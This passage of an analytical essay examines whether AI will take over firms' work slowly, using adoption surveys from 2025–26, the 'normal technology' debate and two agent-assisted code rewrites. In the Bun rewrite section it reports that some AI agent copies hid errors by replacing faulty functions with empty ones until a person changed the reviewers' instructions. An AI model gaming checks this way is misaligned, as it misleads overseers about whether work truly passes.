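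These reasons lead to different futures. If reorganizing is the only obstacle, the insurer eventually gets past it, and AI sets the rules for paying claims, perhaps by 2050. If people insist on control, AI might settle every claim by 2035 while managers still set the rules in 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore forecast both that AI will spread slowly and that people will still be in charge once it has spread. Their case only partly supports the slow-handover argument, because part of it depends on people choosing to keep control, which is not one of that argument's five premises.

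Newman, writing at Second Thoughts, reduces the view to "one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people involved and not to skimp on other safety measures. Newman notes that capable AI would make it more tempting to do otherwise, so the choice could turn out differently from the forecast.

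The market would help keep people in control only while AI makes expensive mistakes. Suppose an insurer pays $8 to have a person check a claim, and each check prevents an average of $20 in losses, so checking is profitable. If a better system makes a quarter as many mistakes, each check prevents an average of only $5 in losses but still costs $8, so an insurer interested only in profit would stop checking. After that, people would stay involved only if the law, customers or the insurer's own principles required it.

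By 2026 Narayanan was putting more weight on politics. In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI shares human values, and said that preventing it would take hard work by policymakers. In a joint statement in Asterisk, the normal-technology and *AI 2027* camps both opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, including tech companies. The *AI 2027* camp added that doing so might make sense later, if someone had rigorously shown that the systems were safe. These positions don't predict what a firm will do when its competitors reduce their checks and lower their prices.

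theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. If some task is still beyond AI, companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This is a fair challenge to the idea that directing AI will remain human work because people are better at it. But people can keep a job that machines do better. A regulator could require a named person to approve every refused claim even if the AI made fewer mistakes.

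### Obstacles outside the machine

The two sides disagree most about whether more capable AI would remove the obstacles to its use. The AI Futures Project thinks it would, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its design. In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan gave the example of medical trials, which can require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

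That example is convincing for medicine, since nobody can observe five years of side effects in a month. But AI can still help with some obstacles outside the AI system. An AI agent could draft the insurer's contracts with repair shops, its training manual and its application to the regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply therefore supports premise 5, that AI won't greatly speed up reorganizing, where firms are waiting for evidence or somebody's consent, but not where they are waiting for someone to do the paperwork.

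Proponents of this view also argue that AI often speeds up tasks that aren't bottlenecks. Earlier software has already made many office tasks fast, and the slow steps that remain tend to involve regulation or other outside constraints. In competitive fields, the gains can also cancel out. If an insurer's customers use AI to write longer and better appeals, the insurer may need its own AI just to answer them as quickly as before.

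Newman suggests two ways AI might avoid the usual delays. It may be flexible enough to fit existing jobs, whereas firms had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. If so, premise 4 fails. AI may also be so useful that bold startups, or countries with few rules, adopt it first and outcompete everyone else, which could make the handover fast even if every existing firm is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against both possibilities depends on safety concerns and on knowledge that firms have never written down, such as which repair shop pads its bills.

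### What would prove the view wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim that is "almost tautological" for many readers. In its shortest form, it holds that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so people have many chances to shape the result. They told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to adopt the view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it. They declined the *AI 2027* team's request to describe 2035 or 2045 because they consider such scenarios meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence.

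Frustrated critics at the AI Futures Project reported that they couldn't get the view's proponents to commit to a date for transformative AI. The critics guessed at something like 50 to 100 years, because the proponents had compared seeing beyond their own forecast to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

The critics are right that the short version of the view says little, since hardly anyone doubts that AI has to be used before it can change much, and this doesn't imply how long the change will take. The forecast that it will take decades is a separate claim that events can refute. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the Asterisk statement that if strong AGI is both developed and deployed within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They also expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

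Still, these tests are slow and partly open to interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so a model that outperformed every expert in laboratory tests wouldn't count as strong AGI until it also worked in the world. A quicker test would measure how long firms take to reorganize around successive generations of AI. If insurers needed five years for one generation and one year for the next, the forecast of decades would look doubtful well before anyone agreed that strong AGI had arrived.

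One forecast in the joint statement has already failed. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by the autumn of 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. This is a reason to trust both camps' forecasts of AI's abilities less. It is weaker evidence about how quickly firms will hand over to AI, because a computer can check a proof, while an insurer has to wait to see whether its new rules for paying claims work.

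### The position in 2026

In Seoul, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity changes how AI affects the world, and named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, as a possible cause. This exception is not entirely clear, because he argued in the same talk that self-improvement wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work, and the 2025 guide extends the thesis to AI that improves itself. But a footnote to that guide says that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if companies achieve self-improvement.

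The term covers very different achievements, which is part of the difficulty. It could mean a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which Narayanan considers an extension of what software has long done. It could also mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. The first would give firms better tools but leave most of their delays in place. Only something closer to the second would plausibly be the exception.

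Narayanan also argued that existing models are capable enough to transform the economy. Firms still have to make them reliable, connect them to other systems and supply the unwritten knowledge of each profession, and governments have to change laws that forbid useful applications. He thought this might take "a couple of decades". This work would continue even if the models stopped improving, so he sees little point in waiting for a decisive release.

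His team at Princeton measured the reliability of models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team counted a system as reliable if, among other things, it gave consistent results, handled small changes in its surroundings and detected its own failures.

The difference matters a great deal to a firm deciding what to hand over. Two systems might each settle 70 percent of an insurer's claims correctly. If one gets every windscreen and luggage claim right and every water damage claim wrong, the insurer can let it settle windscreen and luggage claims without review. If the other fails at random on 30 percent of claims of every kind, somebody has to check them all.

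Narayanan uses software engineering as his example of a job that survives automation. He divides it into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. The coding was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster, the whole job takes 70 percent as long, and an engineer produces about 1.4 times as much. Even instant coding would raise output by only half. This limit follows from the arithmetic, but it holds only as long as people decide and deliver at their old speed. Narayanan said AI was not shortening either task, and that both were arguably growing.

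In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research group called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will limit how fast society transforms. They want to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement with long, open-ended research problems, because AI has advanced fastest on tasks whose results are easy to verify. In their first such test, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

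They founded the group on the expectation of rapid progress, so their forecast now depends more on what happens after a model is released. In 2025 they could also point to researchers crowding around old ideas and to the gap between models' exam scores and useful products. If models keep improving fast, premises 3 and 5, that firms reorganize at human speed and that AI won't greatly change this, have to explain more of why the handover would take decades.

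Kapoor and colleagues think those delays can change. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want technology to fit institutions exactly as they are. In medicine, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing of new drugs and how regulators might reorganize their work. If reforms like these succeed, AI will spread faster than the history of earlier technologies suggests. AI could help with some of them, perhaps by checking trial data for a regulator in a day, but patients would still have to take the drug and doctors wait for the results.

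## How far firms had reorganized around AI by late 2026

Premise 4 of the slow-handover argument is that firms must reorganize before AI can run their work, as factories had to before they got the full benefit of electric motors. If so, surveys should find that many firms use AI, that few have redesigned their work around it, and that those few gain the most. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 found roughly this. But most firms were using AI for only a small part of their work, and that alone could explain why they had gained so little.

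### Firms that use AI at all

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they use AI. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent did, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a government working paper, reported a share of just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Businesses had predicted this quite accurately six months earlier, when over 20 percent expected to be using AI by then.

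Figures from before November 2025 are not directly comparable with later ones because the survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). An insurer that used AI only to write job advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Even under the old wording, AI use rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

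Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69 percent said their firms used AI. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), and nearly nine in ten said their organizations used AI regularly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the Census figure itself nearly doubles when large employers are given more weight.

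| Survey | Whose answers it counts | What counts as using AI | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | American businesses, each counted equally | Use in any business function | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | American businesses, with large ones counting for more | Use in any business function | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, American firms only | Senior executives | Any item on a list that includes text generation, robotics and autonomous vehicles | 78% |
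| McKinsey | People at all levels, more than a third of them in organizations with over $1 billion in revenue | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

Firm size explains part of the difference. Large firms use AI more, but the unweighted Census figure counts a bakery with four employees as much as a bank with 40,000. A list of examples may also remind executives of systems they would not think of if asked about AI in general.

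A firm could count as a user in any of these surveys if its staff only drafted text with a chatbot, so which figure is right matters less for the question of handover. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, and consisted mostly of subscriptions. The typical firm had added little capital, unlike in earlier waves of technology. One cause of the delay in electrification is therefore weaker for AI, since a firm that buys a subscription doesn't have to abandon a building it has already paid for. But the low spending could also mean that most firms had not yet begun the expensive changes.

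### How often workers use it

The polling company Gallup surveys a random sample of American employees. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 percent used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week, and 16 percent daily. A year earlier the figures were 45, 23 and 10 percent, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. In technology, 44 percent of employees used AI daily, but in seven of the ten industries Gallup lists, the share was between 8 and 17 percent.

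Most of this use seems to fit inside existing jobs. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how they collaborated. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* likewise finds the benefits mainly in individual tasks rather than in wider systems of work.

AI's share of working hours was much smaller. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports estimates from a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of all working hours in May 2026, up from an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 percent in August 2024. It saved time equal to 2.2 percent of all working hours.

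At that rate, a firm with 100 full-time employees would save 88 hours a week, about as much as two people work. But the savings would be scattered, such as a few minutes on a letter or half an hour on a report. The firm makes more money only if it uses the time to produce more or employs fewer people, and either effect would be easy to miss in its accounts.

The savings are also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among those who worked, 9 percent said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Fifty-five percent of workers did not use AI regularly.

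### Firms that have redesigned work, and firms that profit

Surveys measure redesign less reliably than use, because each respondent decides what counts as redesign. In May 2026, Gallup asked employees at organizations that had adopted AI whether it had transformed how work gets done there. Only 14 percent strongly agreed, although 65 percent thought AI had made them more productive.

McKinsey asked whether organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI. Nearly three-quarters of its 92 "high performers" said yes, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents whose organizations used AI. The combined share is about 28 percent, ignoring McKinsey's weighting by country. This is twice Gallup's figure, but the surveys asked different people different questions. A vice president at an insurer might call the claims process redesigned when AI begins to draft letters,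 while an adjuster who still reads every file might not.

In the McKinsey survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any increase in operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. The share of high performers, those who attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant, also remained at 6 percent. Among the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent had seen no effect of AI on sales per employee at their firms over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent had seen none on employment. On average, they estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent.

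McKinsey's survey answers suggest that AI is more profitable after firms redesign their workflows. By the figures above, about 16 percent of organizations that had redesigned workflows were high performers, compared with about 2 percent of those that had not. However, about five in six organizations that had redesigned workflows still lacked large profits from AI.

The gap may also have other causes. The same person judged both the redesign and the profit, so an enthusiast could have exaggerated both. High performers spent more on AI, and their senior leaders were more often committed to it. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning organizations, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

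A case study from the MIT Sloan School of Management (2026) describes one success, a healthcare organization that now uses 141 AI tools across its operations. The researchers attributed the difference between success and failure to support that kept the organization's own experts involved in the experiments, rather than to the capability of the technology. This is consistent with the idea that reorganizing matters, but a study of one organization can't show how much that organization would have gained without the support.

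AI can also raise productivity in jobs that have changed little. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found large gains from generative AI among customer-support workers at a software firm. These gains don't refute premise 4, which is about AI running the work. These surveys also did not cover who makes the decisions.

The closest measure is McKinsey's question about AI agents, which it defined as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. In organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent of respondents said they were scaling up agents in at least one function, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. In smaller organizations the share was flat at 22 percent. But a firm can use agents and reorganize around AI while keeping people in charge. High performers, who had redesigned the most, were also more likely to have decided when a person must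 check the AI's output.

Executives give several reasons for moving slowly. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that some executives think entire workflows may need a redesign, while software engineering has already changed a great deal. Banks are holding back because they fear hacks, or having to pay when an agent buys something the customer didn't want. A bank worried about liability could redesign every job and still refuse to let the agent act, so clearer liability rules might help it more than a reorganization.

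### Better-managed firms in Britain

If AI requires more from an organization than other technologies do, well-managed firms should have a particular advantage in adopting it. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, tested this with official survey data from Britain. They scored each firm's management in 2020 from 0 to 1, based on how the firm set targets, tracked performance, dealt with problems, and trained and promoted staff. They then compared these scores with AI use in 2023 among 1,292 firms that either used AI or thought it applicable to their business but had not tried it.

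They found that better-managed firms were more likely to use AI, after allowing for size, age, industry, region and productivity. A firm with a management score one standard deviation higher (about 0.16 on the scale) was about 4 percentage points more likely to use it. The link was less than half as strong for cloud computing, and not clear for robotics, specialized software or specialized equipment. Among management practices, tracking performance and setting targets mattered most.

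Because the management scores came three years earlier, AI use in 2023 could not have produced them. But something else might have caused both, such as strong competition or an ambitious owner. Coyle and colleagues reply that a generally better firm should also adopt more robots and software, which these firms did not. This argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge a weakness in it. AI was new in 2023, while three-quarters of the firms in the wider sample already used cloud computing. Good managers may just be quicker to try new things, in which case the link between management and AI use would fade as AI becomes common.

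The comparison with cloud computing also depends on which firms it includes. Half the firms in the wider sample said AI was not applicable to their business, and the main analysis leaves them out. When Coyle and colleagues counted these firms as non-users, management was more closely linked to cloud computing (0.30) than to AI (0.21). Leaving them out makes sense if they truly have no use for AI, but a badly managed insurer might say AI is not applicable because nobody there has looked into it.

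Another of their checks bears more directly on premise 4. If reorganizing were the main obstacle, good management should matter most when a firm moves from testing AI to using it in everyday work. Among the 849 firms that had tested AI or were using it, Coyle and colleagues found no sign that better-managed firms were more likely to have moved from testing to everyday use. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out such an effect, but it suggests that good managers were more likely to try AI, rather than better at fitting it into the firm.

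The pattern of AI use by firm size also fits poorly with a simple version of premise 4. More recent British figures, in slides that Coyle and colleagues presented in September 2026, show that 24 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 44 percent of those with at least 250. Large firms have more to reorganize, so if reorganizing held back first use, one might expect them to use AI less than small firms do. Large firms also have more specialists and more tasks that AI could do, and they can start with a single department. So the need to reorganize probably does little to delay first use, though it could still delay everything that follows.

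### Is AI spreading faster than computers and motors did?

Americans started using generative AI faster than they had started using the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20 percent of adults. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, 21 percent of employees were using AI at least occasionally at work alone (North State Journal, *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll*, 2026).

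In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) nevertheless calls the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, describes a social process in which early adopters show what is possible and others keep what proves useful. That could be right even though AI is spreading unusually fast, because the same process can run at different speeds.

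Historical figures for electric motors measure horsepower rather than how many factories owned one, so the better comparison is with AI's share of working hours. In 1899, about sixteen years after the first factory motor, motors supplied 4.8 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Generative AI reached 6.3 percent of working hours three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The motors' share grew by about 18 percent a year from 1899 to 1909. AI's share has grown by at least 40 percent a year since August 2024, if the two estimates are comparable.

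The size of AI's lead depends on the starting date and the measure. Counting from 2017, when American factories already used AI to make predictions, would give nine years instead of three and a half, although the 6.3 percent leaves out those older systems. An hour of work with AI is also a weaker measure than a unit of motor power, because the motor did all of the work counted, while a person using a chatbot still does much of the work in that hour. Both figures measure how far a technology had spread, not whether firms had reorganized around it. The motor figures include motors that merely turned the old shafts, and the figure for hours includes AI in jobs that haven't otherwise changed.

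The longest delay in electrification came after that stage, and unit drive took more than 35 years to become the most common system. About 28 percent of McKinsey's respondents reported redesigned workflows after less than four years of generative AI, but an organization could say yes after redesigning two workflows out of 200, a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. The figures show that AI has entered work faster than motors did, but they don't show whether firms will also reorganize faster.

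### An early stage or a lasting obstacle?

Wide use of AI with little reorganization is what we would expect if the slow-handover argument is right. Most firms would be like the mills that attached an electric motor to the old shaft, gaining a little now and waiting a long time for the rest. The weak returns could also be the early dip of a productivity J-curve.

But firms would look much the same early in a fast change. The British study covers 2023, when chatbots were new. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* were judging the three years up to the winter of 2025–26. For much of that time, AI mostly answered questions and drafted text. Even McKinsey's survey ended in June 2026, before the best agents of late 2026 were available. An insurer that gained little from a chatbot in 2024 might gain much more from an agent that can settle a claim from start to finish.

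However, better models alone haven't yet led more organizations to profit from AI. AI improved a great deal between the summers of 2025 and 2026, but the share of organizations crediting it with any profit stayed at 37 percent. People inside firms also expected faster change than they got. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14 percent reported in 2026 that it had.

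Other figures were rising quickly. Among McKinsey's high performers, the share that had redesigned workflows rose from 55 percent to nearly three-quarters in a year, though the group is small and its members change. Executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, about five times the gain they had seen over the previous three. A gain of that size is still far from a transformation, but few of them can have planned for agents that didn't exist when they were surveyed.

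The surveys therefore support a conclusion weaker than premise 4: most existing firms have made little extra profit by adding AI to work they otherwise left unchanged. That could be because they haven't reorganized, but it could also be because they use AI for so few hours, fear liability, or had AI that wasn't good enough. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask insurers what share of claims AI decides without review, what they changed before they allowed it, and how long the changes took.

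## Whether AI agents could reorganize existing firms

An AI agent may be able to help reorganize a firm as well as do its work, whereas an electric motor could drive a machine but people had to decide where to put it. At an insurer, for example, an agent that can settle claims can also propose a different way of settling them, write the software for it and draft the manual. This makes premise 5, that AI will not itself greatly speed up the reorganizing, less secure than the equivalent premise would have been for motors. How far it holds depends on which parts of reorganizing an agent can do and how long the other parts take.

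### Seven parts of reorganizing

| Part | What agents could do for an insurer in late 2026 | What the insurer would still wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a better design | Compare thousands of possible rules using old claims | A trial with real customers |
| Writing down what staff know | Read past decisions, question adjusters and draft the unwritten rules | Adjusters who are willing to explain |
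| Rebuilding software and data | Write and test most of the code | Decisions about what the software should do, and a safe changeover |
| Training people | Write lessons and answer questions at any hour | Practice |
| Settling who has authority | Draft job descriptions and contracts | Agreement among managers, repair shops and the regulator |
| Changing buildings and machines | Draw up plans and order parts | Construction and delivery |
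| Gaining the trust of customers and overseers | Keep a record of every decision for auditors | Months or years of results |

Only the software row is based on large, documented projects. The other tasks in the middle column consist of reading, writing and calculating. Agents can do these, but nobody seems to have measured how well they do them in a working claims department.

AI agents could help a lot when a firm doesn't know which design to aim for, because each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible combinations. They would have saved less time during electrification, because most engineers knew the better layout for large machines by 1904, but factories still took decades to adopt it.

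A better use for AI agents may be writing down what staff know. An insurer that settles 200,000 claims a year has two million files from the past decade. A consultant who spent five minutes on each would need more than 80 years of full-time work, while many agents working at once could read them all in days or weeks. They might discover that adjusters always cut one repair shop's estimates by 15 percent, although no manual mentions it. The files may not show why, and the adjuster who knows may not want to explain it to the system that will take over the job.

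AI may reduce the amount of retraining a firm needs rather than make it faster. If AI settles most of an insurer's claims, the insurer has fewer adjusters to retrain, though those who stay have to learn to check decisions they didn't make. Buildings and machines also matter less to an insurer than they did to a factory owner in 1910. A hospital or a car plant would have more to rebuild, and agents can't make construction crews work much faster.

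Decisions that depend on authority are harder for agents to speed up. An agent can draft ten versions of a contract in an afternoon, but the repair shops still have to accept one. Inside the firm, the heads of claims and finance may both want to control the rules for paying claims, and a better-written proposal won't settle the dispute. A board can end it by replacing people. Jeff Christian, who heads an executive recruiting firm, told Peck that some companies were replacing 20 to 30 percent of their senior executives because those executives couldn't lead a move to AI. Recruiters profit from such changes, so the figure may be too high, but determined owners can clearly shorten this part of the reorganization without help from agents.

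### What is left when half the work becomes fast

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a firm needs 20 years to convert, with 10 years of design and software work followed by 10 years of everything else. If agents do the design and software work k times as fast, the conversion takes

T = 10/k + 10 years.

If agents did their part of the work ten times faster, the firm would need 11 years. If they did it instantly, the firm would still need 10, so almost all the possible saving comes from the first tenfold improvement. Narayanan's software engineer faces the same limit when AI speeds up only the coding.

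The even split is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If design and software took 16 of the 20 years, making them ten times faster would cut the total to 5.6 years. If they took only 4, the total would fall only to 16.4 years.

The order of the work matters too. Suppose the other 10 years consist of 2 years of training, 2 of deciding who has authority, 3 of changing buildings and machines, and 3 of gaining trust. A firm can train people while builders are at work, but customers and auditors can't judge the new system until it is running, so trust has to come last.

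| How the firm converts | Design and software (years) | Everything else (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part after another, without agents | 10 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 | 20 |
| One part after another, with design and software ten times faster | 1 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 | 11 |
| One part after another, with instant design and software | 0 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 | 10 |
| Ten times faster, with training, authority and building side by side | 1 | 3 + 3 | 7 |
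| The same, but the firm needs no new buildings or machines | 1 | 2 + 3 | 6 |

Agents would account for nine of the 13 years saved. A firm without them could also have done the training, building and negotiating at the same time, which would have cut the total from 20 years to 16. Agents would then cut it to 7.

Overlap can even cancel the benefit. If the firm could do the design and software work alongside everything else from the beginning, it would need 10 years with or without agents, because the remaining work would take as long as before.

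AI agents could save a firm more time by designing better organizations than by designing them faster. Suppose the firm needs five attempts to find an organization that works, and each attempt takes two years to design and two years to try out, for a total of 20 years. Agents that design ten times faster would cut the total to 11 years. If their designs are also good enough that the firm needs only two attempts, the total falls to 4.4 years. But if their designs look convincing and turn out to be flawed, the firm might need nine attempts, which would take almost 20 years.

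### Two large software rewrites

The best evidence that agents can shorten any of these parts comes from programmers who used AI agents to rewrite large programs. Programmers used to avoid such projects. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls that in 2000 the software writer Joel Spolsky called the decision by Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

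Bun is a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, made a similar change to the software that runs its Copilot agents. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size had not been affordable before agents.

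| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, which became about 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time to write | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | One engineer, supervising up to about 64 copies of Claude at once | One lead engineer, who spent about three weeks of working time on it, and a supporting team |
| AI bill | About $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices | About $120,000 |
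| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, the copies of Claude translated the rest. One copy wrote the new code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

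None of the new code worked at first. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies of Claude used these as their next tasks. Then they worked through the tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Part of this was a small reorganization. Early on, the copies shared files and kept undoing one another's work, so Sumner had Claude rewrite its working instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Later, some copies hid errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and within a few hours this had stopped. An agent can evidently revise a work procedure, and dozens of others can follow the new version at once without a training course. But a person noticed both problems and decided what to change.

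GitHub's engineers replaced the Copilot runtime one component at a time, using an interface that let the old and new code work together, much as AT&T's switchboards connected manual and automatic exchanges. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 sets of changes, and Engineer's Codex reports that the team released 135 versions to users during the rewrite. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes another Microsoft team that moved a program from Python to Rust while it was in use.

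According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, GitHub's advertised description of its project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents is true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the software to other programs. Jovanović also points out that no person read all 800,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one reader would have needed 40 weeks, several times as long as the agents took to write them. The team had to rely on tests and on reading selected parts, so it handed over some of the checking as well as the writing.

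Anthropic and GitHub both sell the AI they used, and the lead engineers themselves estimated how long people would have taken. Other companies' projects were less dramatic. Engineer's Codex mentions that six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks, and that X rewrote its website with help from agents in just under six months.

### From finished code to a released product

Bun's new code replaced the old in the project's main version on May 14, 2026, but users did not get a stable release, which Bun (2026) announced as version 1.4, until August 20. The writing took 11 days and the release another 98. If three engineers had spent a year on the writing and the release had still taken 98 days, the project would have lasted 463 days instead of 109. By making the writing about 33 times as fast, Claude made the whole project only about four times as fast.

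This comparison is a little unfair to Claude. Version 1.4 also contained new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues, so the rewrite didn't cause the whole wait. Anthropic was already using the new code in its own programming tool, Claude Code, on June 17, 45 days after the rewrite began.

The release was still harder than the team expected. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists missed dates, beginning with a promise in June to release on July 7. Agents were also proposing changes faster than the project could accept or reject them. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that open proposals from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 on July 9 to 2,475 on July 27.

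Lockwood also doubts the $165,000 figure, which leaves out the computers that ran the tests and the work done after May 14. Lockwood calculates that if the later work cost $10,000 a day, which is a guess, the total by late July would have been close to $800,000. In that case, the rewrite cost about as much as employing three engineers for a year at $250,000 each, and the company saved time but not money.

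By August, the Bun team had handed much of its routine work to Claude. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that six months earlier most proposed changes had come from people prompting Claude, and that most now came from Claude prompting Claude. This change was quick for an organization that existed before agents did, but the team is small, works entirely in software and belongs to an AI company.

### Why code with automatic tests is a favorable case

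Bun's tests contain more than a million checks, each of which runs a piece of the program and compares the result with the right answer. An agent that makes a mistake can therefore find out soon and try again without harming anyone. The tests are written in a different language from the program, so they worked on the new version without changes.

An insurer that tests a new system on old claims can only compare the results with what adjusters decided, and the adjusters were sometimes wrong. Old claims also can't show how customers may respond to new rules. If the insurer stops asking for receipts below $500, for example, it may receive many more claims for $490.

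A rewrite is also easier than a redesign because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex argues that new products are harder for agents because nobody can automatically check whether a feature should exist. Sumner kept Bun's structure and behavior the same and postponed most improvements, much like a mill that replaced its steam engine and left the shafts where they were. The project shows that agents can rebuild the software a new organization needs, but it doesn't show that they can work out what that organization should be.

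Despite these advantages, the translation introduced 19 known bugs, which the Bun team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also performed a step the program needed. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the version users received.

Office work has hidden functions of this kind too. An adjuster who phones a customer to confirm an address may notice that the customer's story has changed. If the insurer automates address checks, it loses that chance to catch fraud, and it may never have known that the calls served this purpose.

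Larger and older systems will be harder. Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of one engineer translating a million lines of code in one month. Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, admired the ambition but called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of several million lines within months. Bun's rewrite beat the advertised pace, at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, and GitHub's reached about a quarter of it. But both teams knew their programs well, and neither program was more than a few years old. A bank may depend on decades-old code that has few tests and whose authors have retired.

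Rebuilding software quickly can also leave a firm with code that its staff don't understand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers at one company over 28 months, by the end of which AI tools wrote most of their code. It cites earlier research that found AI-written code weakened developers' understanding of their own programs, but also a controlled experiment in which such code was no harder for other developers to extend later. Bun largely avoided the problem because its new code resembles the old line by line, which wouldn't be true at a firm that redesigned its work at the same time.

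### Little evidence outside software

No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of agents redesigning an existing firm's work outside software. A study would have to compare the time a department took to reorganize with agents to the time similar departments took without them. The healthcare organization with 141 AI tools is the nearest example, but people led its experiments.

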